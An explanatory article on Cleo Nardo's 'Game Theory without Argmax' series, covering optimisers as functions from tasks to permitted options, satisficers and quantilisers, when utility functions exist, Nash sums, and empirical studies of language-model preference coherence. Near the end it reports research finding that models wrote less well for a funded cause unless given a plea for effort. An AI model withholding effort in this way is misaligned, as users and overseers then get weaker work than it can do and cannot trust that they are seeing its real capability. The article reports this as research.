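# Cleo Nardo's "Game Theory without Argmax" and higher-order optimisers

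## What does the series propose, and where does the idea come from?

*Game Theory without Argmax* is a series of posts that Cleo Nardo began in November 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts a good deal of informal AI safety research. Game theory studies agents whose choices affect one another. Its usual model of an agent consists of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the assumption that the agent chooses whatever makes that number largest. Nardo replaces both with a single function that takes a description of the agent's situation and returns the choices the agent might make. This approach, called higher-order game theory, is older than the posts, and most of its mathematics comes from logic and theoretical computer science.

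### The definition

In the classical picture an agent has a set X of options, and an option can be anything the agent chooses: a chess move, a tax rate, a plan for the whole year. A function u from X to the real numbers ℝ gives the payoff of each option. Nardo (2023), in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]*, calls this function the agent's task. The operation argmax takes a task and returns the options with the highest payoff:

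argmax(u) = { x ∈ X : u(x) ≥ u(x′) for every x′ ∈ X }

So argmax is a function whose input is itself a function. A function's type is the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it returns. A task has type X→ℝ, since it turns an option into a number. Argmax takes a task and returns a set of options, so its type is (X→ℝ)→P(X), where P(X) is the collection of all subsets of X, including the empty set. Many other functions have the same type, and Nardo lets any of them, written ψ, replace argmax. Nardo calls every such function an optimiser, even though some don't optimise in the ordinary sense. An option x is optimal for the agent in task u when x belongs to ψ(u).

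The output is a set because even argmax does not always single out one option. Two options may tie for the best payoff, and if every option has the same payoff, argmax returns all of them. It can also return the empty set. For example, an agent who must name a whole number and receives that number as payoff has no best choice, because there is always a larger number.

This makes the model possibilistic, meaning that an optimiser specifies which choices are possible but not how likely each one is. An agent that picks an option ninety-nine times in a hundred can have the same optimiser as an agent that picks it once in a hundred. A probabilistic model would need the type (X→ℝ)→Δ(X), where Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, and a model that predicts a single choice would need the type (X→ℝ)→X.

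Only a choice outside ψ(u) would refute the model. Larger sets therefore make the model harder to refute but less informative, and an optimiser that returns the whole of X in every task is compatible with any behaviour. If ψ(u) is empty, any choice would count against the model. Nardo also suggests another interpretation of the empty set, that the program implementing the agent crashes or never halts when it receives u.

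### Seven optimisers at work

If five options, a to e, have payoffs 0, 2, 5, 9 and 10, argmax returns {e} and argmin returns {a}. In classical game theory, argmin usually represents an adversary of the maximiser. A satisficer accepts any option at least as good as a fixed option, called its anchor point, which might be the default or something a human has approved. With c as the anchor, the satisficer returns {c, d, e}. The economist Herbert Simon held that people and institutions decide roughly this way.

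Argmax with slack accepts any option whose payoff is within a fixed distance of the best, as if the agent could measure payoffs only to limited precision. A slack of 1 gives {d, e}. A better-than-average agent compares each option's payoff with the mean payoff under some distribution over the options. If all five options have equal weight, the mean is 5.2 and the result is again {d, e}. The quantiliser, Jessica Taylor's proposal for a less extreme kind of AI agent, picks at random from the best fraction q of options, as measured by a base distribution. Optimisers leave out probabilities, so Nardo uses a possibilistic version that returns only the set of top options. With equal weights and q at 40 per cent, that set is also {d, e}.

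Finally, a "rock" returns the same set, say {b}, whatever the payoffs. Nardo's examples are DefectBot and CooperateBot, programs that each make the same move in every game. The rock also lets the formalism include things that are not agents, as a degenerate case.

Three quite different rules agree in this task, and a single observed choice could not tell them apart. They separate once the payoffs change:

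| Optimiser | Payoffs 0, 2, 5, 9, 10 | Payoffs 0, 2, 5, 9, 100 | Payoffs 0, 2, 5, 7, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | e | e | e |
| Argmin | a | a | a |
| Satisficer, anchor c | c, d, e | c, d, e | c, d, e |
| Argmax with slack 1 | d, e | e | e |
| Better than average | d, e | e | c, d, e |
| Quantiliser, top 40% | d, e | d, e | d, e |
| Rock on b | b | b | b |

Raising e to 100 lifts the mean to 23.2, so d drops out of the better-than-average agent's set even though its own payoff hasn't changed. Lowering d to 7 instead reduces the mean to 4.8, and c enters the set. The quantiliser depends only on the ranking, which is the same in all three tasks. The satisficer's row is constant only because c's payoff is always 5. Its anchor is the option c, not a fixed threshold, so if c's payoff rose to 9.5 in the first task, d would no longer be good enough and only c and e would remain.

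A satisficer can also have several anchors and accept only options at least as good as all of them. In the first task, a satisficer with anchors c and d accepts {d, e}. If every option is an anchor, the result is argmax, so maximising is a special case of satisficing. Nardo also lists stranger agents, such as one that chooses among the options with the most common payoff.

### Payoffs that are not numbers

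This construction doesn't depend on real numbers, and Nardo's final definition lets the payoffs come from any set R. An optimiser is then any function ψ of type (X→R)→P(X).

Suppose an agent scores each option on two aims: w gets (3, 1), x gets (2, 2), y gets (1, 3) and z gets (1, 1). If the agent uses the second score only to break ties on the first, it will choose w. If it instead counts one option as better than another only when that option scores at least as high on both aims and higher on at least one, it can rule out only z. This leaves {w, x, y}, the Pareto frontier.

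The second agent's ordering is incomplete because it doesn't rank w and x against each other, so argmax could mean either of two optimisers. One returns the options that no other option strictly beats, which gives {w, x, y}. The other returns the options that are at least as good as every alternative, which gives the empty set. The two always agree when payoffs are numbers. Nardo adopts the first as the general meaning of argmax. Under this definition, the fewer payoffs an agent can compare, the more options it may choose, and an agent that can compare none of them might choose any option.

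Payoffs can also be lotteries. For example, one option might yield 5 for certain and another either 0 or 12 on a coin flip. An agent that goes by the average takes the flip, which averages 6, while a cautious agent may prefer the certain 5. Both agents face the same task and differ only in their optimisers. Nardo would like to go further and use states of the physical world as payoffs, so that ψ contains everything specific to an agent's preferences. The next section covers what then happens to the utility function.

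Sometimes the options and the payoffs form the same set. A task u of type X→X turns each option into some option, and the fixed-point optimiser returns those that come out unchanged:

fix(u) = { x ∈ X : u(x) = x }

An optimiser that chooses fixed points already had a good use. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) describes a contest, based on an idea of Keynes's, in which three judges each vote for contestant A or B and the majority decides. The first judge prefers A, while the other two want only to have voted for the winner. If the first two judges split their votes, whoever the third judge votes for wins, so both options are fixed points and the third judge is content with either. If the first two both vote for A, then A wins regardless, and only a vote for A is a fixed point.

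No ranking of A and B captures what the second and third judges want. Hedges and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional model is still possible, but the modeller has to treat the complete list of votes as the outcome and assign a payoff to each list by hand. When no fixed point exists, their version of the operator returns every option, whereas Nardo's returns none.

### Four properties

An optimiser is total if it permits at least one option in every task. A satisficer with a single anchor is total, since the anchor is always as good as itself. Argmax is total when the set of options is finite and non-empty. With infinitely many options it may permit none, as in the game of naming the largest number, where there is always a larger number to name.

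One optimiser is more selective than another if, in every task, the options it permits are all permitted by the other. Argmax is more selective than any satisficer, because a best option is at least as good as the anchor. Many pairs can't be ranked this way, because each optimiser permits an option in some task that the other rejects. In the last column of the table, the better-than-average agent permits more options than argmax with slack 1. But if four options pay 10 and one pays 9.5, argmax with slack 1 permits the 9.5 option and the better-than-average agent rejects it, because the mean is 9.9.

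The third property is consequentialism, which means that an optimiser treats two options alike whenever they yield the same payoff. Hedges and colleagues call such a function closed. Argmax and the satisficer are both consequentialist. The rock is not, because it favours b over any other option with the same payoff. The fixed-point optimiser is not consequentialist either. In Nardo's example, the sine function sends both 0 and π to 0, but only 0 is a fixed point.

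For a consequentialist optimiser it is enough to know which payoffs the agent finds acceptable in each task. A function q of type (X→R)→P(R) supplies them, and the literature calls it a quantifier (it has nothing to do with quantilisers). The permitted options are then exactly those whose payoff is acceptable:

ψ(u) = { x ∈ X : u(x) ∈ q(u) }

For argmax, the acceptable payoff is the maximum.

A consequentialist optimiser is context-independent if q(u) = q(u′) whenever the tasks u and u′ have the same set of achievable payoffs. Argmax is context-independent, since the largest achievable payoff is the same in both tasks. The better-than-average agent is not, because the same achievable payoffs can have different means. If five options have payoffs 0, 0, 0, 5 and 10, the mean is 3, so 5 is acceptable, but if they have payoffs 0, 5, 10, 10 and 10, the mean is 7, so 5 is not acceptable. The satisficer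 is not context-independent either, because the payoffs it accepts depend on which achievable payoff its anchor has.

*Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]* first defined context-independence in a way that excluded argmax itself. A reader corrected the definition, and Nardo accepted the fix in the comments. The definition has to compare acceptable payoffs rather than permitted options, because if two options swap their payoffs, the achievable payoffs stay the same but the best option changes.

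### Where the idea comes from

The type goes back to work on the foundations of mathematics. Escardó and Oliva (2010), in *Selection functions, bar recursion and backward induction*, wanted to explain bar recursion, a technique that logicians use to extract computations from proofs. They started from single-valued quantifiers, which are functions of type (X→R)→R. "For all" is one of these: it takes a statement about x and returns true or false. The maximum is another, which takes a function and returns its largest value. A selection function ε has type (X→R)→X and finds a point at which a quantifier φ attains its value, so that φ(p) = p(ε(p)) for every function p from X to R.

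For the maximum, ε returns a point where the function is largest. For "for all", the equation is known as the drinker paradox, which says that every pub contains a person such that everybody drinks if and only if that person drinks. The selection function finds this person by returning a customer who doesn't drink, if there is one, and any customer otherwise.

Selection functions connect to games through a way of combining them, which Escardó and Oliva call a product. Suppose the first player chooses L or R, then the second player chooses l or r, with outcomes 3 for (L, l), 1 for (L, r), 2 for (R, l) and 4 for (R, r). The first player wants a high outcome and the second a low one. The product first applies the second player's selection function to each possible opening, which gives r after L and l after R. With those replies, L leads to 1 and R leads to 2, so the first player's selection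 function picks R, and the product returns the play (R, l). This is backward induction, the standard method for solving games in which players move in turn. The same product yields backtracking search and a finite form of bar recursion. In this setting, Escardó and Oliva read a selection function as a player's policy, which picks a move based on how each possible move would affect the outcome of the game.

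Their functions always return exactly one option, even when several are tied. In 2015, Hedges and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and economists, defined a selection function as any function of type (X→R)→P(X), which can return several options or none. They noted that the earlier literature had concentrated on the single-valued kind. Nardo calls the same object an optimiser. Their paper also contains closedness, the fixed-point operator and a generalised Nash equilibrium for simultaneous games, so the core of the formalism was in print eight years before the posts.

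The idea also comes from an earlier LessWrong post. In *(A → B) → A* (2018), a short post he describes as a rant, Scott Garrabrant calls the type in the title "the type of agency". Nardo says that readers can take the series as an expansion of this remark. If A is an action and B is a goal, the type expresses that the action happens because it leads to the goal. Garrabrant gives argmax as an example. One commenter found Escardó and Oliva's paper and pointed out the match. Another, MrMind, objected that no single procedure of this type can work for all sets A and B, because it would have to produce an action even when none is available. Nardo answers that the objection no longer applies if the output is a set, because an agent without options gets the empty set.

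Nardo's own mathematical contribution is modest. In the first post, Nardo promises a summary of the literature together with "my own minor extensions". Nardo mainly adds an interpretation in terms of AI safety, identifying satisficers and quantilisers as optimisers in the technical sense, cataloguing the properties above and adding operations such as one optimiser supervising another. *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* discusses equilibrium and sketches how the formalism might cover agents who treat their own choice as evidence of what others will choose. Nardo labels that sketch a speculative extension of the literature.

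The term "higher-order game theory" has two unrelated uses. Nardo takes it from Hedges, and in this sense "higher-order" describes functions that take other functions as input. Nisan's *My take on higher-order game theory* (2021) uses it for agents who think about agents who think about agents. Nisan's example is Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A zeroth-order driver swerves for safety without predicting anything, a first-order driver predicts the other's move and responds to it, and a second-order driver, knowing that the other will respond, resolves to go straight. An optimiser in Nardo's sense doesn't need to reason about other agents or have any beliefs.

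### The posts and their sequels

Nardo wrote the two posts in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, with John Wentworth, Nicholas Kees and Janus as mentors. In Part 1, published on 11 November 2023, Nardo said the next day's post would replace sets of options with a more general notion of collection that includes probability distributions and would therefore admit Taylor's original quantiliser. Nardo postponed this again in Part 2, and hoped to post "by tomorrow" about non-possibilistic agents, sequential choice and mesa-optimisation, where a trained system turns out to be an optimiser with a goal of its own.

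The sequence now has six posts, and none of the four later ones is about mesa-optimisation or sequential choice. The omission matters less for sequential choice, since Escardó and Oliva's product already handles it for single-valued selection functions. The third post, *Uncertainty in all its flavours*, comes closest to the promised treatment of non-possibilistic models. The other three, from 2024, are about social ethics and develop the view that a social planner should decide as if facing the combined fates of everyone in society, for example by living every life in turn.

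The first of them, *Aggregative Principles of Social Justice*, is mainly about how to combine many people's fates into one. *Aggregative principles approximate utilitarian principles* cites the 2023 series and uses the optimiser again. It defines a social choice principle as a function of type (X→S)→P(X), where X is the set of options and S is the set of social outcomes. The function takes the social consequences of each option and returns the options a planner may choose. A utilitarian planner scores each social outcome with a utility function and applies argmax. Nardo's alternative planner translates each social outcome into a single personal one, then applies a model of what a self-interested human might choose. This model is a function of the same type as argmax, but it need not maximise anything. Nardo proves that the two planners permit the same options if the modelled human maximises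 a personal utility function and utilities combine in a way that meets two further conditions.

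## When does such an agent have a utility function?

When payoffs are states of the physical world instead of numbers, the model has to represent an agent's preferences somewhere else, and Nardo puts them in the optimiser. The example is a robot whose goal is unknown, which may be maximising the number of paperclips in the future or the number of happy humans.

Suppose the robot has three options. A factory leads to a future with 1,000 paperclips and 2 happy humans, a clinic leads to one with 10 paperclips and 500 happy humans, and doing nothing leads to one with 10 paperclips and 5 happy humans. Let f be the function from options to futures, and let p(x) and h(x) be the numbers of paperclips and happy humans in a future x.

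In what Nardo calls the subjective account, the robot always uses argmax, and its preferences are part of its task. If it wants paperclips, its task is p∘f (first f, then p), with payoffs 1,000, 10 and 10. If it wants happy humans, its task is h∘f, with payoffs 2, 500 and 5. An observer who doesn't know what the robot wants therefore doesn't know which task it faces. In the objective account, the task is always f, and the observer doesn't know which optimiser the robot uses. One candidate takes any task u and returns argmax(p∘u), and the other returns argmax(h∘u). Both accounts predict that a paperclip maximiser builds the factory and a happy-human maximiser builds the clinic.

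### Four arguments for the objective account

Nardo argues that the objective account is closer to physical reality, because the robot corresponds to the optimiser and its surroundings to the task. In the subjective account every agent has the same optimiser, as if agents differed only in the environments they face. But a classical theorist can also keep agent and environment apart. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva et al., 2015) describes a utility maximiser with one function from actions to outcomes and another from outcomes to utilities, and then composes them. Nardo's argument is therefore a good reason to keep p and f separate, but not to give up p or argmax.

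Nardo also makes a philosophical argument that the subjective account, taken literally, suggests that utilities exist out in the world, that all rational agents seek them, and that the main obstacle to a safe superintelligence is writing down a utility function. The objective account contains only paperclips, happy humans and agents that maximise one or the other. This is a fair warning against a misreading, but neither notation settles whether moral facts exist. A moral realist could include such facts among the payoffs, and an antirealist can treat a utility function as a summary of what one agent prefers. One commenter replied that anyone who calls something a utility maximiser can also name the utility function, for instance by calling it a paperclip maximiser.

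The argument from experiment is the strongest of the four. An observer could learn f by studying the robot's surroundings, and learn the optimiser by putting the robot in different surroundings and recording its choices. In the subjective account, the observer can't vary the task freely, because the task contains the robot's preferences. Nardo grants that this rarely mattered in the past, since everyone knows that a chess player wants checkmate and a shopper wants low prices, but the preferences of AI systems are often unknown.

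Nardo lets the observer read f either from the physical surroundings or from the robot's own model of them, and these can differ. If a robot wants paperclips and wrongly believes that the clinic will produce them, it will build the clinic. An observer who relies on the true f will then conclude that the robot cares about humans. The number of tasks is also a problem. Three options and ten possible futures give 10³ = 1,000 tasks, and the observer has to repeat each one to find every option the robot might choose. In practice, an experimenter has to assume something about how choices in one task relate to choices in another, and assuming a utility function is one way to do this.

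Nardo's last argument is that the objective account doesn't need real numbers. With n options and m futures, a task is a small dictionary of about n·log₂(m) bits, which comes to 9 bits for three options and eight futures, while a real-valued payoff can take infinitely many bits. A commenter objected that a utility function also needs only finitely many bits when the set of futures is finite, and that the dictionary may also need infinitely many when the set is infinite. The commenter is right, and a utility function can even take fewer bits than an optimiser. A ranking of eight futures takes at most 24 bits, whereas a complete table of an arbitrary optimiser covers 8³ = 512 tasks at 3 bits each, or 1,536 bits. Nardo also likens the project to Hartry Field's attempt, in *Science without Numbers* (1980), to restate Newtonian physics without mathematical objects. But sets and functions are also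 mathematical objects, and an optimiser is a function of functions.

### What the definition requires

In the objective account, whether an agent has a utility function is a question about that agent, which could have either answer. Nardo's Definition 4 makes this precise. A function v from payoffs to real numbers is a utility function of the optimiser ψ if

ψ(u) = argmax(v∘u) for every task u : X→R

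The same utility function has to fit every task. For a single task, some function will always fit, because one can assign 1 to the permitted options and 0 to the rest.

Nardo's wording is slightly more general because it allows another optimiser in place of argmax. Suppose a robot accepts any future with at least as many paperclips as there would be if it did nothing. Its utility function relative to satisficing is p. Nardo calls a utility function classical when the optimiser is argmax, and the debate is about classical utility functions.

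For tasks without lotteries, only the ranking given by v matters. Any strictly increasing change to v leaves argmax the same in every such task, for example replacing utilities of 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 4 and 9, or with 1, 2 and 1,000. Nardo says that v is meaningful only up to positive affine transformation, so that v and a·v + b describe the same agent whenever a is positive, but this understates how much of v is arbitrary in these tasks.

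The affine result requires lotteries whose utility equals the average utility of their prizes. In the earlier choice between 5 for certain and a coin flip between 0 and 12, the agent chooses the flip if utility equals the prize. If utility is the square root of the prize, the certain 5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the flip about 1.73, so the agent chooses the certain 5, even though the ranking of the three prizes hasn't changed.

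### Are these agents maximisers after all?

The main objection in the comments is that most of the behaviours Nardo describes already maximise some utility function. The commenter was still waiting for an example of an AI safety problem that requires anything more than utility maximisation. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what inputs the utility function is allowed to take.

Definition 4 lets a utility function v depend only on the payoff. A satisficer with two options, the anchor s and an alternative t, has no such function. Each task here is a pair giving the payoff of s, then the payoff of t. In the task (0, 1), the satisficer permits both options, because t is better than the anchor and the anchor is always acceptable, so v(0) = v(1). In the task (1, 0), it permits only s, so v(1) > v(0), which contradicts the first result.

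A defender of utility functions can reply that v should depend on the option as well as the payoff. This is a natural extension of the objective account, because a complete physical future includes the robot's own action. The satisficer still doesn't fit, as four tasks show:

| Task (payoff of s, payoff of t) | Permitted options | What v must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | s and t | v(s, 0) = v(t, 0) |
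| (0, 1) | s and t | v(s, 0) = v(t, 1) |
| (1, 1) | s and t | v(s, 1) = v(t, 1) |
| (1, 0) | s only | v(s, 1) > v(t, 0) |

The first three rows make all four values equal, and the last row requires two of them to differ.

Other optimisers fit once v can depend on the option. The rock maximises a function that is 1 for its fixed options and 0 for the rest. The judge who only wants to vote for the winner maximises a function that is 1 when the vote matches the winner and 0 otherwise. Hedges and colleagues also describe an agent who earns as much as possible by legal means, but considers illegal actions once one of them pays more than some threshold. That agent also has a utility function, if it ranks illegal actions that pay no more than the threshold below all other actions. Hedges and colleagues object that the modeller has to rebuild such functions whenever the norms change, and cite the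 economist Amartya Sen, who called a preference of this kind "a devised construction".

Like the satisficer, the better-than-average agent has no utility function that depends only on the option and its payoff. With three equally weighted options and payoffs 0, 6 and 10, it permits the second and third, so any such function must give them equal utility. If the first payoff rises to 10, the mean rises to about 8.7 and the agent rejects the second option but still permits the third, although neither of their payoffs has changed. A possibilistic quantiliser that takes the top two of three options makes the same choices in both tasks, so it has no such utility function either. The objection therefore holds for several of Nardo's more exotic agents but fails for those people have proposed as milder alternatives to maximisers.

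A utility function that depends on the whole task would cover these agents as well. Let V(x, u) be 1 if x belongs to ψ(u) and 0 otherwise. Maximising V reproduces any total optimiser, because every task has at least one permitted option, which scores 1. But V only restates which choices are permitted. It can be made to fit every possible pattern of behaviour, and it can't be used to predict choices in a task that nobody has yet observed.

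The commenter also mentioned informational constraints, which make the objection much stronger. If a maximiser always considers the anchor but may overlook any other option, and it picks the best option it notices, it might choose anything at least as good as the anchor but never anything worse. Its optimiser is therefore exactly the satisficer. Likewise, a maximiser that can misjudge each payoff by up to 0.5 might choose any option within 1 of the best, so its optimiser is argmax with a slack of 1. An observer can't tell from the choices alone which description is correct. Hedges and colleagues make a similar point about heuristics in general, that two models can predict the same choices but describe different causes. If somebody improves the agent's attention, the maximiser that overlooks options becomes an ordinary maximiser, while an agent that follows the satisficing rule goes on satisficing.

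### The general condition

Choice theory, the branch of economics that studies which patterns of choice a preference can explain, gives the general answer. The optimiser must first be consequentialist and context-independent. The satisficer is not context-independent, because the tasks (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same menu (the set of achievable payoffs) but different acceptable payoffs.

*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2018) proves that, if there are at least as many options as payoffs, a quantifier is context-independent exactly when it forms the menu and then applies a fixed rule to pick payoffs from it. Utility maximisation is the special case in which the rule picks the menu's highest payoffs under a complete and transitive ranking.

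The rule must also be consistent from one menu to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow formulated this requirement in 1959. If payoffs are removed from a menu but some of the chosen ones remain, the rule must choose exactly those from the smaller menu. Sen later split this into two parts. When payoffs are removed from a menu, the rule must still choose any previously chosen payoff that remains. When payoffs are added, the rule must choose both or neither of any two payoffs it chose before. A total optimiser with at least three options and finitely many payoffs has a utility function exactly when it is consequentialist, context-independent and consistent in this sense.

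Each part of Sen's condition excludes a familiar kind of agent. Hedges and colleagues describe a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. The diner orders the wine at 30 when the choices are 20, 30 and 40, but switches to the one at 20 if the restaurant runs out of the one at 40. No ranking of prices explains both orders. Argmax with a slack of 1 violates the other part. It accepts both 0 and 0.6 when they are the only payoffs, but when 1.2 is also available, it still accepts 0.6 but rejects 0.

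The requirement of three options matters because an agent that faces only pairs could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without violating Arrow's condition, as no menu would contain all three. An experimenter who offers only pairs can detect such cycles but not inconsistencies like the diner's.

### Do trained networks become maximisers?

Nardo thinks the usual arguments for studying only classical agents are probably overrated, and gives a reason from machine learning. A neural network is not a classical agent when its training begins. Nardo conjectures that it gradually comes to resemble one, probably after a period of non-classical agency. If so, a theory of how agency emerges would need to describe how the training loss varies over the whole space of optimisers. The possibilistic formalism can't do this yet, because finitely many options and payoffs give only finitely many optimisers,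 and training by small steps needs a continuous space, such as one made of probabilities.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of trained language models fit a utility function. They asked 23 models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500 possible states of the world. They fitted the choices with a statistical model in which each outcome's value is a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean and spread, and the outcome with the higher draw is preferred. The fit was better for larger language models. The rate of cycles among three outcomes (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

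These results fit the later part of Nardo's conjecture, in which networks come to resemble maximisers. Mazeika and colleagues compared different models, not successive stages of one model, so their results don't show a non-classical phase during training. They also didn't test Definition 4. A bell curve gives either option some chance of winning, so the matching possibilistic optimiser would always permit both.

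Later work suggests that some of the coherence comes from averaging. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, kept the orders separate. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven moral principles and twelve sets of questions per model. A single ranking matched the majority choice on every pair in 36 of the 60 sets, whereas coin flips would produce a consistent ranking of seven items about once in 416 attempts. But the ranking was often weak or unstable. In only 8 sets did at least 90 per cent of the choices on each pair follow the ranking, and reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. After averaging over all twelve sets, four of the five models seemed to have a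 clear ranking, but it matched none of the individual sets.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model contains several coherent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. They tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, and a mixture of rankings often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking. They also reject every single-utility model whose noise is the same for all items. This objection only partly applies to the model of Mazeika and colleagues, whose noise can differ between outcomes. Real cycles still count against that model, and Chawla and colleagues found some. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, one model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and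 the old woman rather than the athlete. Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures, which fitted only 13 of their 60 sets.

Pairwise tests can't check consistency across menus, but Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also used menus of three. They asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1. They then added a third investment, worse than both others on return and risk, and measured whether the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, where 1 means no change and 0.122, for a single comparison, means the odds shifted about fifteenfold. These shifts violate a stricter condition than Arrow's, because odds can shift a long way without changing which option is the favourite. Buchanan and Foster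 conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. The models had to answer immediately, as in Wasson and colleagues' study, and might choose differently if they could reason first.

A utility function that fits a model's choices in one kind of task also may not predict its behaviour in another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the utility fit with seven models and predicted 94.4 per cent of unseen choices on average. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

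This alone doesn't refute the fitted utilities, because a pure maximiser would write its best text in both cases as long as it preferred even the low-ranked outcome to nothing. A second experiment is harder to reconcile with maximisation. Zhou and Ackerman promised funding for a children's hospital in every prompt and added a plea for effort to half of them. The plea improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so without it the models had not been doing their best for the hospital.

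## What happens when agents that do not maximise play a game together?

In a game, the payoff of an agent's option also depends on what the others choose, so an optimiser has no task until the other choices are known. Like classical game theory, *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* starts from a complete list of the players' choices and checks whether each player might make their listed choice given the others.

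### From a profile of choices to an equilibrium

Let Xᵢ be the options of player i. A profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ) contains one option for each player, X is the set of all profiles, and a game is a function g from X to a set of payoffs R. The deviation map Uᵢ describes how player i alone can change a profile:

Uᵢ(x)(α) = (x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, α, xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

Applying g to the result gives g∘Uᵢ(x), a function from player i's options to payoffs. This is a task in the earlier sense, and player i faces it if x is what the players choose. The profile x is a higher-order Nash equilibrium if

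xᵢ ∈ ψᵢ(g∘Uᵢ(x)) for every player i

All players share one payoff set. In Nardo's example, a maximiser, a satisficer and a quantiliser each order from a menu, and the barman mixes their orders into a single cocktail, which is everybody's payoff. The customers differ only in their optimisers. The framework recovers the classical Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice, when each payoff is a list of n numbers, one for each player, and player i applies argmax to the i-th number. If the players instead use argmax with slack, the result is the known epsilon-equilibrium, in which nobody gains more than a fixed amount by deviating.

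Nardo points out that the definition does not refer to what the players believe. An economist might explain the choices by the players' rationality and knowledge, an evolutionary biologist by natural selection and a machine learning engineer by training. Leaving beliefs out is correct as long as each optimiser responds to the task its player really faces. If two drivers in Chicken each wrongly expect the other to swerve, both will go straight. Each maximises in the situation they imagine, but their crash is not an equilibrium.

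### Would a satisficer cooperate with a quantiliser?

Nardo opens Part 2 with this question about the prisoner's dilemma but doesn't work out the answer. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D), and the payoffs are:

| | Player 2 chooses C | Player 2 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 chooses D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, D pays exactly 1 more than C.

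Let player 1 be a satisficer and player 2 a quantiliser with equal base weights on C and D. The quantiliser permits an option when the strictly better options carry less than 0.4 of the weight. It permits D because nothing is better, and rejects C because D is better and carries 0.5 of the weight, so it always defects.

The satisficer's choice depends on its anchor. If the anchor is C, the satisficer accepts both C, because the anchor is always acceptable, and D, because D is better. The equilibria are then (C, D) and (D, D). If the anchor is D, the satisficer rejects C, and only (D, D) remains. So a satisficer anchored at C might cooperate while the quantiliser defects, which gives the satisficer 0 when it could have secured at least 1 by defecting.

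The quantiliser's base distribution can change this. Suppose it puts 0.7 on C and 0.3 on D, perhaps because most people cooperate. Only D is better than C, and its probability is below the 0.4 cutoff, so the quantiliser permits both. If the other player is a satisficer anchored at C, all four profiles are then equilibria, including mutual cooperation. The model gives no way to tell which of the four is likely.

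Only the order of the payoffs matters to either agent, but their size matters to players who use argmax with slack. With a slack of 1, all four profiles are equilibria because nobody can gain more than 1 by switching, whereas with a slack of 0.5, only (D, D) is one.

### The Nash sum

For two players with optimisers ψ_A and ψ_B, consider the function that takes any game g : A×B→R and returns its equilibria. Its type is (A×B→R)→P(A×B), which is the type of an optimiser whose options are pairs. Nardo calls this optimiser the Nash sum and writes it ψ_A ⊕ ψ_B:

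(a, b) ∈ (ψ_A ⊕ ψ_B)(g) exactly when a ∈ ψ_A(g∘U₁(a, b)) and b ∈ ψ_B(g∘U₂(a, b))

One can therefore treat the two players as a single agent whose task is the whole game. Combining this agent with a third player gives the same equilibria as considering all three at once, and the order in which the players are combined doesn't matter. This way of combining players predates the posts. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) calls it the Nash product and mentions an earlier version called the "sum of selection functions".

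Nardo uses three games to show why an optimiser needs such a general type. In each game, the players have some convenient property that their sum lacks.

The first property is totality, which means permitting at least one option in every task. Each maximiser alone has this property. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match while player 2 wins if they don't. In every profile, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so two maximisers have no equilibrium and their sum returns the empty set. If the definition of an optimiser excluded the empty set, the sum of two optimisers would not always be an optimiser.

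The second is utility maximisation. Two maximisers in the prisoner's dilemma both defect and get (1, 1), though both prefer (2, 2). *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) uses the same payoffs to show that a pair of maximisers need not behave like a single maximiser. This example alone doesn't rule out a peculiar utility function that ranks (1, 1) above (2, 2), but adding a second game does. Suppose each player gets 2 for C and 1 for D regardless of what the other does. Then (C, C) is the only equilibrium. In both games (C, C) yields (2, 2) and (D, D) yields (1, 1), yet the pair defects in the first and cooperates in the second. No utility function fits both choices, even if it can depend on the chosen profile as well as the payoff.

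The third is consequentialism. In Nardo's story, Angelica is babysitting her cousin Tommy, and each has a cookie. If only Angelica is awake, she steals his. If only Tommy is awake, he causes mayhem and both get into trouble. If both are awake or both asleep, each keeps one cookie. The only equilibrium is both awake, because when both are asleep Angelica would rather wake up and steal. The pair therefore permits one profile and rejects another with the same payoff, so a quantifier, which specifies acceptable payoffs, could not describe it. Nardo adds that consequentialism depends on what counts as a payoff. If the payoff also records who was awake, the two outcomes differ and the pair is consequentialist.

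When a commenter asked whether this was trivial, Nardo agreed that the mathematics is but said that it motivates the choice of type. If agents were utility functions or quantifiers, combining two of them would produce something of a different kind. Combining two optimisers gives another optimiser, so definitions and theorems about several agents reduce to the case of one. This is a good reason for the definition, but the reduction helps only with theorems that hold for every optimiser. A theorem about total, consequentialist or utility-maximising agents may hold for each player and fail for their sum.

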